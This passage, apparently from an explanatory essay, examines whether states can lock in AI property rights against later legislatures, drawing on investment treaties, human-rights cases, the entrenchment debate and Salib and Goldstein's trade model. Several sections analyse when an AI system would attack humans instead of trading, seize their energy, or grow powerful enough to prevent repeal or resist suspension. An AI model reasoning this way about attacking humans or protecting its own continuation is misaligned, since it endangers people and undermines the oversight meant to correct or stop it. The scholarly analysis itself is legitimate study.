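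A UK government could also withdraw from the Convention on six months' notice, as the Conservative Party and Reform UK have promised to do. The UK would remain liable for violations committed before it left, but the Convention has no 20-year sunset clause.

### Who could hold the sample grant

No international tribunal has ruled on a promise to an AI system, so the following applications are inferences.

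The property guarantee and the trade agreement in Zeph's case both cover natural and legal persons, and an AI system is currently neither. If a foreign country such as Singapore granted an AI system legal personhood, the system might count as a juridical person of Singapore under the treaty, even if Australian law treated it as an object. An Australian exclusion law could not take away a status that Singapore had granted. But Australia and the other treaty members could agree that AI systems were not investors, and a tribunal would probably respect that agreement.

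A foreign company is a safer holder of the agreement. It should sign in year 0 and supply the drug design itself, since the tribunal in Zeph's case treated technology and know-how as possible contributions. If the AI system signed first and transferred the agreement to a new foreign company in year 5, as the election approached, the company would look much like Zeph. The state making the promise also needs a suitable treaty with the company's home country, and many pairs of rich countries have none.

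Investment treaties do not treat every asset as an investment. A Slovak bank bought more than €500 million of Greek bonds and brought a treaty claim over the 2012 exchange. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015, holding that the bonds did not qualify as an investment under the treaty between Slovakia and Greece. The company in the sample grant should therefore choose a treaty that expressly covers bonds and long-term service contracts, and sign a separate arbitration clause in case a treaty claim fails.

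### The three acts of year 6

If the state seized the whole holding without payment, a qualifying foreign company would have a strong treaty claim for the holding's market value. A legal person in the UK would have a similar complaint at the European Court of Human Rights. Neither would be likely to get the computing contracts back.

The levy is harder to challenge because many investment treaties exclude most tax disputes. These treaties often still cover taxes that amount to expropriation, and the levy has a good chance of qualifying as one, since it would take about 160 percent of the holding's income in the first year. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated the property guarantee by taxing part of a dismissed civil servant's severance pay at 98 percent, although the overall rate on her severance was only about 52 percent. A levy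 that took most of the income but left the capital would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

The AI system itself could cite two Strasbourg cases against an exclusion law. In one, Greek courts had refused to hear a lawsuit by a Catholic church in Crete because the church had never formally acquired legal personality. The Strasbourg court ruled for the church in 1997, partly because Greek authorities had accepted for decades that it could own property. An AI system that the state had treated as an owner since year 0 could make the same argument.

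The other case involved the Russian oil company Yukos, which complained to the Strasbourg court in 2004 about enormous tax demands. Russian authorities liquidated the company in 2007, but the court kept the case open because a government could otherwise end a complaint by dissolving whoever had made it. In 2014 the court awarded Yukos's shareholders about €1.87 billion. Russia has not paid. The Council of Europe, which oversees the Convention, expelled Russia in 2022.

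A foreign company would keep its own legal status under an exclusion law, but the state could forbid it to run an AI system or supply one with processing time. The state might then invoke national security, as Honduras has done. A claim against Australia may soon test that argument again. AFTINET (2026) reports that the Chinese owner of a company with a 99-year lease on the port of Darwin filed a treaty claim in 2026, after the government moved to end the lease on security grounds.

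### What stays within reach

A state can still seize or regulate whatever is on its territory. If it issued the bonds under its own law, it can rewrite them, as Greece did. If a foreign company issued them and a foreign bank holds them, the state needs help from a foreign court, and courts generally refuse to collect another country's taxes or enforce its confiscations abroad. The bonds would then be much safer, though the bank's home country could pass an exclusion law of its own or freeze the account. In 2022 European governments froze about €200 billion of Russian central bank reserves, most of them held in Belgium.

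Even if foreign law governs a contract for processing time, the legislature can order a domestic data center to stop serving AI systems. The foreign company would then be left with a claim for damages. Contracts with data centers in several other countries would avoid this problem if the AI system could use those data centers from where it was running.

The AI system may be the most exposed. If its weights are stored on machines inside the state, officials can seize those machines or threaten to switch them off unless the system gives up its foreign assets. A company with independent human directors abroad could refuse to hand over the bonds. But if the AI system alone controlled the company, the threat might succeed even though all the bonds were outside the legislature's jurisdiction.

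## Arguments for and against binding future legislatures on AI

Even where a government can protect AI rights from its successors, it may be wrong to do so. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether legislatures should be able to entrench their decisions, and much of that debate applies to AI. AI adds further problems, because nobody knows what these systems will be like in 30 years or how powerful they will become.

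### The argument for allowing entrenchment

Posner and Vermeule want to discard the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. They would let Congress add a clause to an ordinary law saying that only a two-thirds majority can repeal it, provided the law violates no other constitutional limit. Their argument has four premises:

- Entrenchment is logically possible.
- The US Constitution does not forbid it.
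- It is sometimes useful.
- It resembles things that legislatures already do to their successors, such as borrowing money, selling land and going to war.

To show that entrenchment is possible, Posner and Vermeule imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. A later majority might try to repeal the voting requirement first, but the law can require a two-thirds vote for that too. The majority could also evade the law by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area." Posner and Vermeule answer that courts regularly deal with evasion, for example in tax law. That answer may be less reassuring for AI systems, because an American court that is unsure whether a disguised tax breaks a government promise will usually rule for the government.

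Their simplest example of how binding future legislatures can be useful is public debt. A lender might accept a lower interest rate if repudiating the debt required a supermajority. They also cite James Madison's 1790 letter to Thomas Jefferson. Madison warned that if laws expired on a fixed date, most property rights would lapse with them, and "the most violent struggles" would break out over whether to revive the old rights.

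Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenching clause. They think a legislature that ignores one acts illegally even if no judge intervenes. This view is coherent, but it offers little to an AI system that has kept its side of a bargain and needs a court to enforce the government's side.

### Three replies

Eule (1987), in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, had already attacked the premise about the Constitution. He describes legislators as agents whom the people appoint for a limited time. Once an agent's authority ends, he can no longer bind the people who appointed him, so a legislature cannot bind the voters who elect the next one. A constitution can, because it comes from the people themselves. Eule admits that this contrast is imperfect. In the 1780s, Noah Webster asked why Americans trusted constitutional conventions to bind posterity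 when their members were "neither wiser nor better" than legislators.

Eule also accepts that every law constrains the future to some extent. If Congress refuses to fund nuclear weapons in one year, a later Congress can reverse the policy but cannot recover the lost time. He distinguishes these practical consequences from a loss of legal power. This distinction answers the comparison with war well. It is less convincing for debt, because a later Congress has a legal duty to repay a bond, although it keeps the power to tax and spend as it likes.

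Eule also thinks legislatures exceed their mandate when they retroactively undo their predecessors' work. Applied to the sample grant, his theory seems to imply that the voters of year 6 should be free to end the 30-year protection from special taxes but would have a weaker claim to bonds that the AI system had already earned.

In "Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation" (2003), John C. Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied to Posner and Vermeule that entrenchment is both unconstitutional and undesirable. In their view, the rule against it follows from the Constitution's procedure for making laws and from the principle that present majorities govern. They worried that a party with a brief, narrow majority could keep its policy on a subject like abortion in force long after voters had removed it from office.

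John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport accepted that entrenchment can be useful, but in "Symmetric Entrenchment" (2003) they objected to letting a simple majority do it. They argued that if a law needs a two-thirds vote to repeal, it should also need a two-thirds vote to pass, because a broad majority is more likely to choose something worth keeping. New Zealand's parliament already follows this principle, but that did not prevent the dispute over its water clause.

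A symmetric rule would make AI rights very difficult to entrench now. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered US voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll supports both sides, because it gives an AI system good reason to fear repeal but also suggests that a legislature entrenching its rights would be binding a public that had never agreed to them.

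### Serkin's test

Most of this debate concerns laws that claim to be unrepealable. Serkin points out that governments, especially local ones, can get nearly the same result through private law. He describes four ways to do it:

- A city can sign a long contract, for example with a company that will build and run a prison.
- It can give up property, perhaps by granting a conservation group the right to stop development on public land.
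- It can borrow, or commit future tax revenue to a particular project.
- It can allow someone to build on land or destroy a resource, which leaves later governments with fewer choices.

Serkin does not think these arrangements are always bad. For example, a company might agree to clean up a chemical spill only if the city promises it favorable regulation later. Serkin would weigh the benefit of letting private parties rely on such promises against the loss of freedom for later governments. Entrenchment is harmful when the loss outweighs the benefit. But the government making this comparison has a reason to get it wrong, because it benefits now and leaves most of the loss to its successors. Serkin therefore wants legal safeguards for the future, such as eminent domain.

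The sample grant does fairly well on this test. The AI system gave up a drug design because it relied on the promise, and a later legislature can free itself from the promise by paying a known price. A statute giving every AI system permanent property rights does much worse. When it passes, no AI system has given anything in return, and the cost to later governments depends on how many systems there will be and what they will own.

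### How secure a promise needs to be

The main argument for binding successors is that a capable AI system has little reason to rely on a promise that the legislature can withdraw at will. This does not mean that the promise has to be unbreakable. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth 3 to the AI system, and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. Suppose the system makes 100 exchanges a year, and each year there is a fixed chance that the legislature will end the trade for good. Ignoring interest, the expected value of trading is one year's gains divided by that chance:

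> At a 10 percent risk: 300 ÷ 0.10 = 3,000
>
> At a 5 percent risk: 300 ÷ 0.05 = 6,000

The system does better by attacking if the risk of repeal is above 6 percent and by trading if it is below that. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why an imperfect legal protection could still matter. A contract that halved the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent might change the system's choice.

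Alexander and Simon (2026) suggest in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that giving AI systems the rights that companies have may be adequate for commerce, but that when each side fears destruction, only rights no state can revoke may reliably produce cooperation. They defend this claim in a companion paper. They do not think current systems qualify for such rights, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

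### Deciding before the facts are known

Jeremy Bentham objected to irrevocable laws because they let people who know less about a situation overrule people who know more, and his objection applies unusually well to AI. Hoel and Aguirre argue that only a conscious being could deserve the rights humans have, and that today's neural networks are probably not conscious. Even a conscious AI system, they argue, might have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because such systems increasingly work as swarms. But Hoel, a prominent opponent of AI rights, also says in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) that it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because the system runs on silicon, which leaves the question open for future systems.

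Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on economic facts that nobody can know yet, though not on whether AI systems are conscious. In their model, peace lasts only while humans and AI systems each have something to gain from the other. They argue that both could still gain even if AI systems became better than humans at every job. A system short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. But humans need energy to live, so a system short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself and take the humans' energy too. A legislature making a 30-year promise would not know which shortage would come.

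Critics have made a similar argument against the exclusion laws. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that none of these laws expires or requires a review as the science develops. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance of AI systems having some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it. He thinks a scientific body such as the National Academies should, at a minimum, be able to trigger a review.

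Rost exaggerates when he says these laws settle the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. His better point is that a law can have lasting effects without formal entrenchment. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to promote gun control. Although Congress did not ban research on gun violence, funding for that research fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years.

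These reasons against locking in exclusion apply equally to locking in rights. Rost warns that the exclusion laws will still apply to systems very different from those legislators had in mind, and a 30-year grant of rights would have the same defect. However, ending a mistaken grant may require compensation, while a mistaken exclusion could leave conscious beings without protection or give capable systems a reason to fight.

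Rost's ten-year limit is harder to apply to rights than to exclusion. As Madison's warning suggests, a fixed end date would encourage both sides to prepare for a struggle. It would also weaken cooperation in Salib and Goldstein's model, where trade is unlikely to survive if both sides know which exchange will be the last. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting the right to acquire new property expire unless renewed, while protecting what AI systems had already earned.

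### Whether rights would make AI systems too powerful

The fear of irreversibility appears in the title of *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Aguirre. "Forever" is too strong as a claim about law, since a determined legislature can undo nearly any grant that is not in a constitution. A grant would become irreversible only if AI systems gained enough power to prevent its repeal.

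Brakel notes that a developer can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight, and that every copy would have nearly the same interests. He quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears companies with no humans in them that lobby politicians and sue people. Brakel also warns that AI companies could escape liability by letting such entities make risky decisions and then fail. This adds to Serkin's worry about future costs, because the companies that benefited from the arrangement would have money to spend on preserving it.

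Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could increase the danger if an AI system is strong enough to threaten humans but still has something to lose, and uses its rights to grow so powerful that it no longer needs peace. They reply that conflict with such a system is practically certain without rights, so at worst the rights delay it.

The safety argument for granting AI systems rights depends largely on how likely conflict is without those rights. Suppose humans would lose half of all early conflicts and every conflict fought after an AI system had grown rich. If an early conflict is certain without rights, humans face a 50 percent chance of defeat, and rights make them safer as long as they lead to a later attack less than half the time. If the chance of an early conflict is only 20 percent, the chance of defeat without rights is 10 percent, and rights make humans safer only if they lead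 to a later attack less than 10 percent of the time.

Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. A system that broke these rules could lose money or access to certain transactions. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that the law could stop recognizing AI systems' contracts and property if the systems used their wealth to become more dangerous to humans. Under their proposal, legislators would therefore need to keep the power to restrict these rights for good reasons and to add duties as AI systems change, and a promise that froze the law for 30 years would interfere with that.

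In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new legal category of companies that AI agents could own and run. Harari objected that no human would be accountable for them. Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026) reports Milei's reply that legal personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the state could fine them, disable them, seize their assets or dissolve them. Those powers may reassure voters, but they could also make an AI system less willing to rely on Argentine law. A government could make both more comfortable by limiting seizure to proven violations and having a court decide.

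### Permanent rights with an off-switch

Alexander and Simon try to combine rights that no government can revoke with a power to stop a dangerous AI system. They see no difficulty for AI systems with the kind of personhood companies have, which a state can end at its discretion. The difficult case is a future system that the law recognizes as a natural person with a right to continue existing.

They propose suspending the system and saving its weights and current state, so that someone can restart it later. They compare this to quarantine, detention before trial and involuntary psychiatric commitment. In each case, American law lets the government restrict the liberty of people who keep their other rights, as long as it has a strong enough reason and follows a fair procedure. They think the same principles would permit suspension in almost every case that matters for safety, although permanent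 deletion would be much harder to justify.

Allowing suspension is better than choosing between irrevocable rights and none, since a mistaken suspension can be reversed. But the system still depends on a later government to restart it. If a legislature never did so, the result would be much the same as deletion, without an open decision to delete. The law would therefore need to limit how long a suspension can last or require regular hearings, and to provide a human representative for the suspended system. Suspension also leaves open what happens to the system's property. A court could similarly freeze the assets during the suspension without transferring them to the state.

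### Trade as a substitute for legal protection

Salib and Goldstein do not rely mainly on legal form to protect AI rights. They consider whether AI systems should have political rights such as voting, which would let them defend their property against future governments. But voting would also let them compete with humans for public money, a zero-sum contest. Salib and Goldstein reach no firm conclusion on political rights, but they observe that foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants keep their property and contracts even though they lack some or all of those rights. Few governments tax them so heavily that their property and contract rights become worthless, because that would destroy the trade that made those rights worth granting.

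Salib and Goldstein also consider the objection that law makes no difference because humans and AI systems will follow their interests regardless. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbors in close-knit communities often settle disputes by informal norms. Salib and Goldstein answer that an economy of humans and AI systems would involve strangers making complicated deals, for which norms are not enough. Judges are also unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract if the written law denies it contract rights.

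They think law could help humans and AI systems coordinate even if it could not change what either side stood to gain. Once trade is possible, their game has two stable outcomes, because each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate and by attacking if it expects an attack. Granting rights shows AI systems which outcome humans intend. The signal may be more convincing if humans have to give something up to send it.

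Legal form matters more on this last point than in the comparison with foreign companies. A legislature gives up little by passing an act that a simple majority can repeal, so the act is weak evidence of what later legislatures will do. A signed agreement with a large payment for breach is better evidence, because a government that expected to break it would be less willing to sign.

### When seizure pays more than trade

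This argument is weakest when a legislature expects to gain more by taking AI systems' property than by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein use war to explain why rivals usually prefer to compromise. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent, so both would do better under any division that gave each of them more than 40 percent. A statute ordering the transfer of bonds, by contrast, destroys nothing and is very likely to succeed. The legislature can therefore expect to get nearly the whole amount, and its main loss is the trade it gives up.

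Suppose the state could take the sample grant's $100 million holding without paying compensation, and money earns 5 percent a year. A legislature that considers the remaining 24 years should leave the holding alone if trade with the AI system brings the public more than about $7.2 million a year. If it considers only the four years before the next election, trade would have to bring in more than about $28 million a year.

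A legislature's concern for its reputation can protect a single AI system. Suppose 100 systems each hold $100 million, and trade with each brings the public $5 million a year. If the legislature seized one system's holding and the others stopped trading in response, the public would gain $100 million but lose trade worth about $1.8 billion over the next four years. Seizing every holding at once would instead bring in $10 billion, which is more than the trade would be worth even over 24 years (about $6.9 billion). An exclusion law would affect all AI systems together, so the threat of losing their trade would do less to prevent it.

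Foreign companies have faced the same problem. Libya and Kuwait nationalized oil concessions after the companies had found the oil and built the wells. The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, because an investor loses bargaining power once it has invested. An AI system that has delivered its drug design is in a similar position, and it has no home government to retaliate on its behalf.

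Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade works best for an AI system that owns little and still has valuable work to do. As the system saves more, seizing its savings becomes more attractive unless the value of its future work grows as fast. An enforceable duty to pay market value for whatever the state takes would remove the financial gain from seizure, even if the legislature did not care about future trade. Wealthy AI systems would need this protection most, but opponents of AI rights worry most about the power of those same systems.
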